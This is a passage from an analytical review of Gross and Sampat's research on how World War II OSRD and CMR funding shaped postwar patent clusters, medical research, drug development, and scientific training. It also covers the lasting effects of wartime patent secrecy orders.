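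Zero has no logarithm, so this version leaves out clusters with no OSRD patents and any year in which a cluster had no patent filings. In a second version, Gross and Sampat sorted the funded clusters into four equal groups by OSRD rate and compared each group with clusters that had no OSRD patents.

### How large the effect was

Before 1940 the clusters grew at about the same rate, whatever their later OSRD rate. The heavily funded ones pulled ahead during the war, fell back briefly when it ended, and then began a long climb. According to Gross and Sampat, doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970.

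The coefficient βₜ is an elasticity, so doubling the OSRD rate multiplies patents by 2 raised to the power βₜ. If doubling the rate raises patents by a given proportion, the elasticity is the logarithm of one plus that proportion, divided by the logarithm of 2. A 30 per cent gain implies an elasticity of ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2, or 0.38.

The true elasticities are probably lower, because Gross and Sampat seem to treat their coefficients as the percentage increase from a doubling. In their analysis of new firms, for example, they describe coefficients of about 0.16 to 0.25 as increases of 15 to 25 per cent, though the exact increases would be 12 to 19 per cent. If they did the same with patents, the elasticities were 0.20 and 0.30.

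| | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated gain from doubling the OSRD rate | 20% | 30% |
| Elasticity, if the stated gain is exact | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Elasticity, if the stated gain is really the coefficient | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gain from doubling, using the lower elasticity | 15% | 23% |

The study's five-year averages fit the lower figures better. For patents without government funding, the coefficient was 0.19 in 1960–64 and 0.22 in 1965–70, so doubling OSRD's share of a cluster's wartime patents would raise later patenting by 14 and 17 per cent. These are still large effects for a programme that ended in 1947. If two clusters were alike in 1930, and OSRD funded 5 per cent of the wartime patents in one and 10 per cent in the other, inventors in the second would have been filing about a sixth more patents a year by the late 1960s.

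The 2022 working paper estimates that patenting in 1970 was 60 per cent higher in the quarter of funded clusters with the highest OSRD rates than in unfunded clusters. Its conclusion gives 40 to 50 per cent for "treated" clusters without specifying which ones. The lower range may be an average over all the funded clusters, since the gap was smaller in clusters with lower OSRD rates, but the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

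The result is similar when the economists weight patents by how often later patents cite them, count patents per resident, or use metropolitan areas instead of counties. It also persists when they drop California, Massachusetts, New Jersey or New York, the states with the most OSRD patents.

The main finding survives when cluster-years with no patents are included, but the effect shrinks more than Gross and Sampat suggest. To keep the zeros, they replaced the logarithm with a similar function that is defined at zero, and they call the results similar and, if anything, more precise. The coefficient for patents without government funding in 1965–70 fell from 0.22 to 0.17. For all patents by firms, it fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

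### Would these places have grown anyway?

OSRD did not award contracts at random. MIT, Caltech and Harvard received 46 per cent of the money, and places with such institutions might have done well after 1945 without any wartime contracts.

The cluster constants solve part of this problem. If Cambridge always produced more patents than other places its size, α_ic accounts for that. The constants do not correct for OSRD choosing places that were already growing faster than others, so the study depends on parallel trends, the condition that heavily and lightly funded clusters were growing at similar rates before the war.

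There is good evidence that the clusters OSRD funded heavily were not already pulling ahead before the war. For patents without government funding, the coefficient for 1935–39 was −0.006, with a margin of error of about 0.024, so doubling the later OSRD rate went with a pre-war difference of no more than about 2 per cent in either direction. In a 2024 American Economic Association interview, *The roots of US innovation clusters*, Gross acknowledged that the places OSRD drew on were more inventive than others before the war, but said they were not pulling further ahead. In estimates that include cluster-years with no patents, the heavily funded clusters were growing slightly more slowly in the late 1930s, which makes it less likely that their later lead was just a continuation of an earlier one.

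Parallel trends before the war do not rule out a change that would have happened afterward even without OSRD. Gross and Sampat respond that OSRD chose projects for their value in the war, not for their long-term promise. They compare this to an experiment in which places need not be chosen at random, as long as the choice of technologies was unrelated to their peacetime future.

That condition is hard to accept for electronics. Radar, computing and semiconductors might have boomed after 1945 without OSRD, and places with many physicists and radio engineers would have gained the most. The equation is vulnerable to this because δₜ is the same for every field. If electronics grew faster than chemicals nationwide, and OSRD had put more into electronics, βₜ would include some of that national growth as if OSRD had caused it.

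Gross and Sampat partly answer this by splitting the sample into six broad fields and running the equation for each, so that electrical clusters are compared only with other electrical clusters. The effect is clearest in electrical and electronic technology, where a doubling of the OSRD rate led to 40 per cent more patents by 1970. Most but not quite all of the overall result comes from this field. But the category combines nuclear and X-ray equipment and semiconductors with lighting, and these had very different prospects in 1945. Giving each narrower field its own yearly constants would be a better test, and other economists could run it with the data and code that Gross and Sampat released in 2023.

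### Inventors who moved

A gap between two places can widen because one gains inventors from the other. If two counties each produce 100 patents a year and a company moves a laboratory that produces ten of them from one county to the other, one will produce 110 and the other 90, a gap of 22 per cent, while the national total stays the same. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their equation measures how much the gaps between clusters widened and cannot show how much of the difference was new invention.

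Some of the growth in heavily funded clusters probably came from elsewhere. Lightly funded clusters lost ground after the war, and a small OSRD contract is unlikely to have harmed them. It is more likely that companies moved research from these clusters to the leading ones. By the early 1960s, firms that had previously patented in the same field in other counties were patenting more in heavily funded clusters. Counties with high OSRD rates did not grow faster in population than others, so the shift did not involve large movements of people.

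The economists found that a cluster also gained when OSRD had funded other fields in the same county, and that it gained more if the fields were similar. A county with a lot of wartime communications research, for instance, would be expected to gain more in computing than in drugs. The effect was still strongest in the field that OSRD had funded.

### The leading counties and the Boston area

Gross and Sampat also separated the 5 per cent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s from the rest. A higher OSRD rate led to more patents later only in that top 5 per cent, which is at most about 150 counties. Estimates for small counties are less certain, because many of them had no patents in a given field and year.

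Even among the leading counties, those with high and low OSRD rates grew alike until the war, so the result does not simply reflect big centres doing better than small ones. OSRD contracts sped up growth where there were already many inventors, but there is no sign that they could start a new centre from almost nothing. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of the first working paper, also concluded that the wartime effort did not create the clusters but widened the differences between them.

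The best-known example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Cambridge, the home of MIT and Harvard. Inventors there filed 446 OSRD patents from 1941 to 1948, more than three times as many as in any other county. Before the war, Middlesex produced more patents than other counties in Massachusetts, but its patenting was not growing noticeably faster. Annual patenting in Middlesex roughly doubled during the war, returned to about its old level afterwards, and rose rapidly from the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s it was about twice the pre-war level, while patenting in most other counties in the state had changed little.

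The pattern was much more extreme in communications, where patenting in Middlesex County rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its pre-war level, and by 1965 was more than ten times as high as in 1935. These multiples start from a small base, but they show where the wartime radar work had a lasting effect. The county later became the centre of the electronics and computer industry along Route 128, the road around Boston. This was the country's leading technology district before Silicon Valley.

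Boston was not an electronics centre in 1940, so it is a fairly good test of what wartime research could do for a place that was strong in science but weak in the industry that later grew there. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945 and most of its staff returned to universities. Lincoln Laboratory opened in 1952, run by MIT with Air Force money, at about the time that patenting took off. Evidence from Middlesex County alone therefore cannot show whether the growth came from the Rad Lab's legacy or from new Cold War military spending.

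### Why the lead lasted

The effect of OSRD's research programme, which ended in 1947, grew for more than twenty years, although it would normally be expected to fade. Gross and Sampat examined three possible reasons: inventions that built directly on OSRD's work, continued government money, and agglomeration, the tendency of firms and inventors to do better near others in the same field.

If later inventors were mainly developing OSRD's inventions, their patents should cite OSRD's patents. The economists therefore separated postwar patents that cited OSRD patents from those that did not, and found that all the growth came from the second group. Most of the growth also came from outside the firms that had produced OSRD patents. Later patents by people who had worked at the Rad Lab and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory did not account for most of the growth either.

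These tests show that the lead did not depend on the original contractors and their patents. They are weaker evidence that OSRD's knowledge and people did not matter. If an engineer learned microwave techniques at the Rad Lab and then founded a company, the company would count as "everyone else", and its patents might not cite anything from the war. Much of what OSRD learned also spread through reports and people, and an engineer's former colleagues could learn from him without leaving any trace in the patent records.

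Cold War funding is the most obvious rival explanation, because the government kept paying for research in many of the same places. Where the OSRD rate was twice as high, the postwar share of patents funded by the government was about 38 per cent higher. Counties with a lot of OSRD work were also more likely to have one of the new federally funded research centres. Most of these centres were in the nuclear field, and several had grown out of the atomic programme.

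Gross and Sampat tested this explanation by controlling for each cluster's postwar share of government-funded patents, letting its effect vary by year. The estimated effect of OSRD hardly changed. They also found similar effects of OSRD in clusters with high and low postwar shares. In clusters with high OSRD rates, patents without government funding grew about as fast as those with it. By the late 1960s, their elasticities were 0.22 and 0.21, respectively.

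This makes it unlikely that government research contracts were the main cause, but it does not rule out a role for the Cold War. The test counts government money only when it led to a patent. An electronics company could grow on Navy orders for finished equipment and patent inventions it had funded itself, and those patents would look private. The government also chose where to spend after the war partly because of what OSRD had built there, so it is difficult to separate the effects of OSRD and postwar spending by holding one constant.

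The remaining explanation is agglomeration. Economists usually say firms gain from being close together because they can share costly facilities, find suitable workers more easily, and learn from one another. A cluster with an early advantage attracts more firms, which makes it more attractive still. A burst of spending can therefore have a permanent effect.

Several findings fit this account. The table gives the elasticities for patents by different kinds of firm in 1965–70 and the implied gains from doubling the OSRD rate.

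| Firms filing the patents | Elasticity | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Firms already patenting in the cluster | 0.18 | 13% |
| Firms in the same county, new to the field | 0.10 | 7% |
| Firms with no earlier patents | 0.09 | 6% |
| Firms from other counties, already in the field | 0.04, not clearly above zero | 3% |
| Firms from other counties, new to the field | about zero | none |

The growth came from several sources, and established local firms contributed the most. Firms with no connection to either the place or the field did not contribute, so clusters had a limited ability to attract firms.

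Patents in the heavily funded clusters also cited earlier patents from the same cluster more often. By the late 1960s, the share of their citations that did so had risen by 0.6 percentage points for each 2.7-fold increase in the OSRD rate, about 15 per cent of the average share of 4 per cent. The increase is consistent with agglomeration, but it is small in absolute terms, and citations are a rough guide to learning because patent examiners add many of them.

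Patenting in these clusters also became less dominated by a single company. The largest patent holder's share fell by about 6.5 percentage points for the same 2.7-fold increase, from an average of around 66 per cent. Gross and Sampat describe company towns turning into places with many kinds of researchers. Part of the decline is probably arithmetic, because the largest holder's share tends to fall as the number of patents grows, whatever the cause. In a cluster with one patent a year, for example, that share is 100 per cent.

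The evidence on new firms is the least reliable. Including cluster-years in which no new firm filed a patent lowers the elasticity for new firms in 1965–70 from 0.09 to almost zero. High OSRD rates therefore went with more patents by new firms where some already existed, but did not clearly bring new firms to places that had none.

Gross and Sampat settled on agglomeration as the explanation mainly by ruling out the alternatives, and they cannot tell which of its three mechanisms was at work. They could not track workers between employers, which would be the best test of whether clusters made hiring easier. Their results fit agglomeration, but a combination of former OSRD staff, military customers and good local universities might produce something similar.

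### Jobs and new firms

The study also looked at 1980 employment in seven electrical and electronic manufacturing industries, from household appliances to electronic components, and linked each industry to related kinds of patents. Gross and Sampat report that counties with any OSRD patents connected to an industry had about 90 per cent more people working in it than counties with none. But their coefficient of 0.88, in an equation of this kind, means about 2.4 times as many, so the difference may be larger than they say. Doubling the OSRD rate was associated with more than twice the employment.

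The employment results are the weakest in the article, although ITIF cites them as evidence of positive spillovers from government research. The main problem is the lack of prewar figures. The government's county employment statistics begin in the 1940s, and the early ones do not divide industries finely enough. The economists could compare each cluster's patenting with its own past, but for employment they can only compare counties in 1980. A county that already had many radio factories in 1935 would probably have received OSRD contracts and had many electronics workers in 1980, even if the contracts had no effect on employment. Gross and Sampat therefore advise caution, but they add that some of the industries, such as electronic components, hardly existed before the war, which limits how large any earlier lead could have been.

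The estimates are also imprecise. The coefficient for the OSRD rate in the fullest version is 1.06, with a margin of error of about 1.13 either way, so the true effect could be zero. The first version of the paper, which NBER summarized in 2020, reported that doubling a county's OSRD patents was associated with 60 to 65 per cent higher employment in communications and electronics in the 1970s. The later version uses a different measure of OSRD's presence and a wider set of industries, so the two figures need not agree, but the size of the effect depends on how economists measure it.

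The data on new firms are better in one respect, because they go back to 1920. They come from Dun & Bradstreet, which collects information on businesses for lenders, and give the year each firm was founded. Doubling the OSRD rate was associated with a modest rise in the number of electrical and electronic firms founded in the 1940s and 1950s, and with roughly a doubling by the 1970s. Counties with any OSRD patents already had slightly more new firms in the 1930s, which suggests that their advantage began before the war, but the difference then was small compared with what followed.

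Dun & Bradstreet's list is from 1980, so it leaves out firms that had closed by then. If electronics firms in the leading clusters were more likely to survive, the list would overstate the share of electronics firms founded there. As with patents, neither set of figures can show whether the new jobs and firms added to the national total or would otherwise have gone to other counties.

### From radar to an industry

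Counts of firms by county don't explain how a wartime laboratory turns into a peacetime industry, so Gross, Sampat and Maria Roche traced the Rad Lab's staff. The lab published a list of its former staff in 1946, and MIT's archives have their addresses and first postwar jobs. The three economists matched these records to patents by hand. According to Gross and Sampat, many of the researchers moved to Cambridge, and some stayed after the laboratory closed. *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche 2024) is the latest work on the subject.

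Radar is a natural case to choose because it had obvious civilian uses, such as air traffic control and communications. It can show how a co-ordinated programme leads to new industries, but not how often this happens.

### American invention compared with Britain and France

If the fields that OSRD funded heavily were going to grow quickly everywhere after 1945, patenting in those fields should have grown just as quickly in other countries. Gross and Sampat compared patents granted in the United States with patents granted in Britain and France, using the same 131 international technology classes for all three countries. They sorted the classes by the share of American patents in each that OSRD funded, and compared the years before 1940 with the years after 1945.

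The comparison starts with the postwar growth of American patenting in a class, subtracts the growth of British and French patenting in the same class, and then subtracts the same gap for classes in which OSRD had funded nothing. This cancels out a worldwide boom in electronics, which would raise foreign patents too, and a general American boom, which would also raise patents in the classes OSRD had not funded.

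In the classes with the highest OSRD rates, American patenting after the war was still more than 40 per cent higher than expected from the comparison with foreign patenting, and the gap was smaller in classes with lower rates. The first version of the paper put the difference at more than 50 per cent by 1970. The figures are probably compatible, because the 40 per cent is an average over the postwar years and the 50 per cent is for the end of a period in which the gap was growing. Before the war, American and foreign patenting in these classes followed similar trends.

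The economists also compared American and foreign inventors who applied for patents in the United States, which avoids differences between patent offices. The gap in the most heavily funded classes was much larger in this comparison. In classes with little OSRD funding, American inventors may have lost a little ground to foreigners. That would be consistent with the United States moving some inventive effort from other subjects into electronics and communications, in which case the gains in those fields overstate how much total invention rose.

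The comparison with Britain and France is the best evidence against the idea that electronics would have grown the same way without the war effort, but neither country is an ideal benchmark. Britain had its own large radar programme and had given the United States the magnetron, so its inventors also had a wartime boost, which would make OSRD's effect look smaller than it was. The war had badly damaged both countries' economies, and Germany had occupied France, which would make the effect look larger. Neither country spent as much as the United States on military electronics during the Cold War. Within the United States, clusters with more government-funded research after the war could be separated from those with less, but there is no similar test between countries. The 40 per cent therefore includes any of America's lead that came from later military spending, as well as the part that began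 with OSRD.

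## Effects on medicine and drug development

CMR's contracts produced only 81 patents, so the patent study could show little about medicine. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat therefore looked at papers, new drugs and medical textbooks. They concluded that CMR's wartime results were mixed, but that the subjects it supported grew much faster than others after the war. This study was still a working paper in May 2026, according to Sampat's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

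### CMR's record during the war

American military medicine was much better in the Second World War than in the First. Disease killed about as many American soldiers as injuries did in the First World War, but only about 7 for every 100 who died of injuries in the Second. The Army's annual death rate from infectious disease fell from 10.4 to 0.15 per 1,000 soldiers.

CMR deserves only part of the credit. The earlier figure includes the influenza pandemic of 1918, and doctors already had the sulfa drugs when CMR began. Gross and Sampat also warn that diagnosis had changed between the wars and that the Army fought in different places. Hospital admissions for malaria, for example, rose more than fourfold because so many men served in the tropics.

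The results of CMR's programmes varied widely. Its researchers found a safe dose of atabrine and showed the value of penicillin, but attempts to synthesize penicillin failed and chloroquine came too late for the war. The historian Kendall Hoyt, whom Sampat cites, calculated that CMR and other agencies helped develop new or better vaccines for 10 of the 28 vaccine-preventable diseases identified in the twentieth century. Within two years of CMR starting work on influenza, the country could make 10 million doses of one vaccine for the Army. Work on an anthrax vaccine made little progress because nobody had done enough basic research before the war.

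Blood research started before CMR existed, when the Navy asked Edwin Cohn, a chemist at Harvard Medical School, for a blood substitute it could store and ship. He first tried a protein from cows' blood, which was no use in people. He then isolated albumin from human blood, and doctors used it to treat casualties at Pearl Harbor. CMR paid Cohn and others to improve the process and test the product.

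### Matching contracts to papers

Gross and Sampat found records of 590 CMR contracts, 573 with outside contractors and 17 with government agencies. They compared these with 5.5 million natural and health science papers published between 1930 and 1970, using Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications.

Gross and Sampat sorted the papers and contracts by subject using the Medical Subject Headings, a list of nearly 30,000 terms, such as "Penicillins" and "Burns", that the National Library of Medicine uses to index journal articles. The library's indexing software suggests headings for a text and gives each a confidence score. They ran it on the papers' titles and on the contracts' titles and summaries, then dropped the headings with low scores.

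They counted a subject as funded if any contract dealt with it, whatever the cost, because CMR sometimes contributed co-ordination more than money, as it did with natural penicillin. Their equation resembles the one in the patent study:

asinh(Papers_mt) = Σ βₜ × Funded_m × Yearₜ + α_m + δₜ + ε_mt

Here *m* is a subject heading and *t* a year. Funded_m equals one for subjects with a CMR contract and zero otherwise. The remaining terms have the same meanings as in the patent study, with subjects in place of clusters. The coefficient βₜ measures how much the difference between funded and unfunded subjects had changed from 1930 to year *t*.

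Many subjects had no papers in some years, so Gross and Sampat used the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh), a substitute for the logarithm that also works for zero. They read the coefficients as percentages, which is only roughly right. With a coefficient of 1, a subject with 10 papers a year would rise to 27, an increase of 170 per cent, while a subject with none would rise to about 1.2, an increase that can't be expressed as a percentage. Ordinary logarithms gave similar but less precise results for little-studied subjects.

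### New subjects and established ones

The main finding depends on how much scientists had studied a subject before the war. Gross and Sampat split the subject headings into two groups at the median number of papers published in the 1930s.

Before 1940, little-studied subjects that later received CMR support were growing hardly any faster than unfunded ones. They then grew sharply. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), their lead over unfunded subjects reached nearly 100 per cent by the early 1950s and was still about 60 per cent in 1970.

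The lead of established subjects peaked at about 40 per cent in 1946 and had fallen below 20 per cent by 1970, roughly its level in 1940. It is hard to attribute even this temporary rise to CMR, because these subjects were already pulling ahead before the war and so fail the test of parallel trends. CMR may have changed what researchers did within these subjects, since in the 1940s they appeared in 20 to 30 per cent more new combinations with other subjects each year, such as a familiar disease with a new drug.

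Gross and Sampat show the uncertainty of their main estimates only as bands on a chart, but they give figures for a separate test by type of contractor. For little-studied subjects on which universities held contracts, the coefficient was almost zero in 1935–39, with a margin of error of 0.04. It was 0.88 in 1951–55 and 0.61 in 1966–70, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.3. The postwar effect is well above zero, but its size is uncertain.

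The effect also varied greatly among CMR's divisions. The physiology division, which studied problems such as shock and nutrition, had a coefficient of 1.10 in 1951–55, with a margin of 0.48. Malaria research received 22 per cent of the money but had no lasting effect on the number of papers.

### New drugs, patents and textbooks

For drugs, Gross and Sampat used a published list of 1,010 new products that 126 firms introduced in the United States from 1940 to 1975. They estimated effects up to 1970 by comparing drug categories in which CMR had worked to those in which it had not. They also compared drug firms that had held CMR contracts or made penicillin for the War Production Board to other drug firms.

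The table gives the extra number per year, with the 95 per cent range in brackets. Drug estimates are relative to 1940–45 and patent estimates to 1930–34.

| Extra per year | 1951–55 | 1956–60 | 1966–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in each CMR category | 1.4 (0.4 to 2.4) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.2) | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| New drugs from each wartime firm | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) |
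| Drug patents citing science, each wartime firm | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.0) | 4.3 (2.0 to 6.6) | 4.6 (2.4 to 6.8) |
| Other drug patents, each wartime firm | −0.7 (−2.2 to 0.8) | 0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) | 1.3 (−0.8 to 3.3) |

The surge in new drugs had faded by the late 1960s. Antibiotics do not explain the surge, since excluding drugs against infection lowers the 1950s estimates for drug categories by less than a fifth.

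The drug results have a serious weakness. The list of new drugs begins in 1940, so nobody can check whether the wartime firms were already pulling ahead in the 1930s, and they were probably stronger firms to begin with. The twelve wartime firms in the study introduced an average of three new drugs each from 1940 to 1945, compared with 0.7 at other firms. By 1956–60 the averages were 10.5 and 1.5. Output had grown about three and a half times at the wartime firms and about twofold at the others, so much of the boom also reached firms outside the programme.

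The patent results are more convincing because they start in 1930. Before the war, the two groups of firms were equally unlikely to cite scientific papers in the text of their drug patents. In 1951–55, a wartime firm was 54 percentage points more likely than other firms to file at least one drug patent citing scientific papers in a given year, allowing for the earlier difference, with a margin of 17 points. The groups did not clearly differ in patents that cited no science. Citations are only a rough sign of how a firm discovers drugs, but the change fits other evidence, such as Pfizer's hiring of biologists and chemists after its success with penicillin.

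To see whether the research reached ordinary doctors, Gross and Sampat matched the indexes of nine editions of the *Cecil Textbook of Medicine* from 1930 to 1959 and four of the *Merck Manual* from 1940 to 1961 to the same subject headings. In 1947 *Cecil*'s coverage of CMR's subjects had not clearly grown more than its coverage of other subjects. The coefficient for this difference was 0.26 in the 1951 edition and 0.38 in 1955, with margins of error of about 0.08 and 0.09. In the *Merck Manual* it was 0.15 in 1950 and 0.24 in 1956, with margins of about 0.04. Merck had taken part in the wartime research and might have favoured its own subjects, but the increase was larger in *Cecil*. Neither book shows how many patients benefited.

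### What CMR left behind

CMR closed with the war, so Gross and Sampat looked for things that researchers could go on using. They found six kinds.

| What remained | Wartime example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs and possible drugs | Chloroquine | Became a major malaria treatment |
| Research tools and techniques | Instruments that measured gases in airmen's blood | Research on breathing and lung disease |
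| Technology platforms | Centrifuge methods for making vaccines | Standard in the industry by the 1960s |
| Research capabilities | Pfizer's experience with penicillin | Turned a chemical manufacturer into a drug company |
| Collaborations | Cohn's links with blood banks and firms | Supported his postwar research |
| Fundamental knowledge | Studies of how poison gases damage cells | Opened new questions about cell metabolism |

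Wartime research on steroids led to several drugs, though it failed to meet its military purpose. In the 1930s Edward Kendall, a biochemist at the Mayo Foundation, had extracted hormones from the adrenal glands. During the air war over Britain, rumours spread that pilots on both sides were taking such hormones to fight fatigue and fly higher. The National Research Council held a conference on the hormones in early 1941, and the OSRD's Committee on Medical Research (CMR) later took over the work. CMR brought together biologists, chemists and companies, circulated their progress reports, and paid for research on making the hormones synthetically.

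Tests showed that the hormones did little for airmen, but CMR kept paying to synthesize them, a decision the historian Nicolas Rasmussen called "curious." After the war, doctors tried one of Kendall's substances, now called cortisone, against arthritis and other diseases, and it became one of the most celebrated drugs of the period. Kendall shared a Nobel Prize in 1950. According to Basil Achilladelis, a historian of the drug industry, all the companies in the project introduced related drugs in the 1950s because the technology had spread among them.

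Companies were already rushing into hormone research in the 1930s, so cortisone might have arrived without CMR, though probably later. The statistics cannot settle this. Hormones have the largest estimated effect of any CMR programme, but the margin of error is close to zero, which usually means that the estimate rests on only one or two subjects.

Most of the evidence for the six kinds of asset comes from historians and from CMR's own researchers, many of whom wrote in 1948 about what they expected their work to lead to. Gross and Sampat did not measure how much each kind contributed.

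### Basic science and its applications

Much research policy assumes what economists call the linear model, in which basic science comes first, followed by applied research, then products, then their use. Bush drew on this model in 1945 when he called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". If the model were complete, a programme as practical as CMR should have affected mainly clinical research.

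Gross and Sampat tested this on the little-studied subjects by sorting papers by whether they appeared in basic or clinical journals. In the long run, CMR's subjects had 25 to 30 per cent more clinical papers and 40 to 50 per cent more basic ones than expected from a comparison with unfunded subjects. Both types also grew under two other ways of sorting papers, but by different amounts, so the larger figure for basic research is uncertain.

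After DDT came into use as an insecticide, biologists wanted to know how it killed insects. Having penicillin let doctors study how it worked and which infections it cured.

But Sampat found that earlier fundamental research had made nearly all of the wartime medical programmes possible. Cohn could develop his method for separating blood so quickly because he had spent years studying proteins with Rockefeller Foundation money. Bush thought the country had been "living on our fat" during the war, using up knowledge while its scientists were too busy to add to it. The historian Donald Swain also thought that basic medical research had suffered.

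The evidence therefore supports an exchange in both directions. It does not show that directed research is the better investment, because nobody can observe what the same $21 million would have produced if scientists had chosen their own topics. Gross and Sampat accept Bush's case for funding basic science but argue that later stages of research may deserve public money too. In their February 2025 abstract, they wrote that their results challenged the linear model. They left that claim out of a later abstract and stressed the growing links between science, industry and government.

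### The National Institutes of Health and other explanations

When the Committee on Medical Research (CMR) closed, the Public Health Service took over about forty unfinished contracts. These began the programme through which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds outside researchers. NIH also adapted CMR's system of expert review. The wartime penicillin panel became NIH's first "study section", on syphilis, and there are now more than 250 such panels. But NIH let scientists propose their own topics and gave up most of CMR's active management. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the early grants programme, later said that wartime needs had justified telling scientists what to work on, but that this was not NIH's purpose.

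NIH's budget has grown about a thousandfold since the war, after inflation, so its money could explain much of the growth in CMR's subjects. Gross and Sampat controlled for whether NIH had funded each subject between 1948 and 1970, and the estimates for CMR hardly changed. The test is crude because it treats a subject with one small grant the same as one with hundreds, so it may miss some of NIH's effect. It could also remove part of CMR's real effect, since CMR's funding may have led NIH to fund some of the same subjects.

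Sampat suggests that wartime leaders may also have used their influence to win more money for their own fields. James Shannon, who had worked on atabrine, later became director of NIH, and Cohn helped shape its research on blood. Growth from this influence would still be a result of the war effort, but it would not show that wartime research opened better opportunities.

War might stimulate medical research even without a government programme. To test this, Gross and Sampat tracked papers published from 1905 to 1929 on the subjects in a 1918 Red Cross handbook of war medicine. They found no lasting growth in the number of papers. This makes it less likely that military need alone produced the World War II pattern, though the United States fought for only about a year and a half in the First World War and had far fewer medical researchers then.

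CMR may also have backed subjects that were about to grow rapidly. For each year from 1939 to 1946, Gross and Sampat listed the five new headings that later attracted the most papers. CMR had supported 18 of these 40, including seven that appeared in 1939 or 1940, before CMR existed. Flat growth in the 1930s cannot rule this out, because a subject with almost no papers has no trend to measure. Penicillin had none before the war, yet the Oxford group had shown its promise in mice a year before CMR began.

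Companies needed peacetime buyers to keep developing a product, even one that had succeeded in wartime. Antibiotics, for example, gave doctors another way to treat pneumococcal disease and probably shrank the market for the wartime vaccine against it.

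## What the mobilization cost and who was left out

Without the war, the scientists who built radar and tested penicillin would have done other research and trained students. Bush was worried about both losses by the summer of 1945. In his July report to President Truman, he estimated that the war would reduce the number of bachelor's degrees in science and technology by about 150,000, and he expected a shortfall of about 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955.

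### Lost training and research

Time reported the loss as 167,000 potential scientists and doctors, the sum of the figures for bachelor's degrees and doctorates. This total counts some people twice, because anyone who would have earned a doctorate would normally have earned a bachelor's degree first. The doctorate figure is smaller but matters more for research, since it covers people who would have been trained to do original work.

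Conscription caused most of the shortage. According to Bush, the armed forces had taken every physically fit graduate student who was not doing war research, and young men ready to study science at college could not start. As far as he knew, no ally or enemy had come so close to shutting down its scientific training. He thought too many young scientists had gone into uniform, where the services did not always use their skills. OSRD's recruitment of professors added to the problem.

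The shortage of scientists would take years to repair because a doctorate took at least six years from the start of college. Nobody leaving high school in 1945 would be ready for research before 1951. Bush wanted the services to search their records for men with scientific talent and send them back to their studies while they were still in uniform. A committee under Henry Moe, who ran the Guggenheim Foundation, also proposed 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, at a cost of about $30 million a year. Students who accepted them would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could call up in a war or other emergency.

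Bush's estimates were forecasts that he was using to ask for money. Some of the missing degrees were probably delayed rather than lost, because the government was already paying for veterans to study. Even so, laboratories would have fewer new researchers for several years.

The research that scientists put aside is harder to count. Patent applications are a rough measure for industry, and they fell by nearly 50 per cent by 1943, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022). Invention may have fallen by less, since busy companies can invent without patenting. OSRD's contractors offset little of the decline. They filed about 3,400 applications, and Gross's figures imply roughly 280,000 from all inventors during the war.

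### Secret patents

Some inventors who did apply for patents could not use them. On 1 July 1940 Congress authorized the Patent Office to keep an application secret, and withhold the patent, for as long as publication might harm public safety or defence. When an application seemed relevant to defence, the usual examiners sent it to reviewers from the Army and Navy, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and OSRD. One reviewer's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four bodies had to agree to lift it.

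An inventor who received a secrecy order had no right of appeal. He could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if he eventually got a patent. From 1941, disclosing the invention could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, or one for every 25 patents filed. From 1942 to 1944 they covered between a quarter and a third of patents in computing and communications, a category that included radar. At the height of the war they covered more than half of patents in some narrower fields, such as cryptography and synthetic rubber. The Patent Office lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

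Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945. To see how the orders affected firms and other patent holders, he estimated this equation:

Yᵢₜ = Σ βₜ × Secrecy rateᵢ × Periodₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

The subscript *i* denotes one patent holder in one field, and *t* denotes a five-year period. Yᵢₜ equals one if the holder filed any patents in the field during that period and zero otherwise. The secrecy rate is the share of the holder's applications in that field from 1940 to 1945 that the Patent Office ordered secret. The constants αᵢ and δₜ serve the same purpose as in the study of OSRD's patents. Gross compared two periods in the 1930s with three between 1946 and 1960, and included only holders who had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy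 order.

Patent holders with high secrecy rates were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mainly from holders with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and from those without OSRD contracts. Holders that had worked in only one field before the war were also more likely to stop patenting altogether.

They may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks they more likely did cut research, because large firms would have switched to trade secrets faster than small ones. Some firms may instead have left military fields when war orders ended. The equation cannot rule this out, because δₜ is the same for every field.

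Gross also tested whether secrecy held back other inventors. Nearly all the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention filed in 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only months. He compared each secret patent with others from the same field and year, then looked at how the difference changed with filing date. Among patents from outside OSRD's programme, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than secret ones filed in 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern.

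The gap came mostly from inventions filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a time without permanently suppressing the original ideas. The Patent Office did not print citations until February 1947, so the study misses some of the earliest follow-on work.

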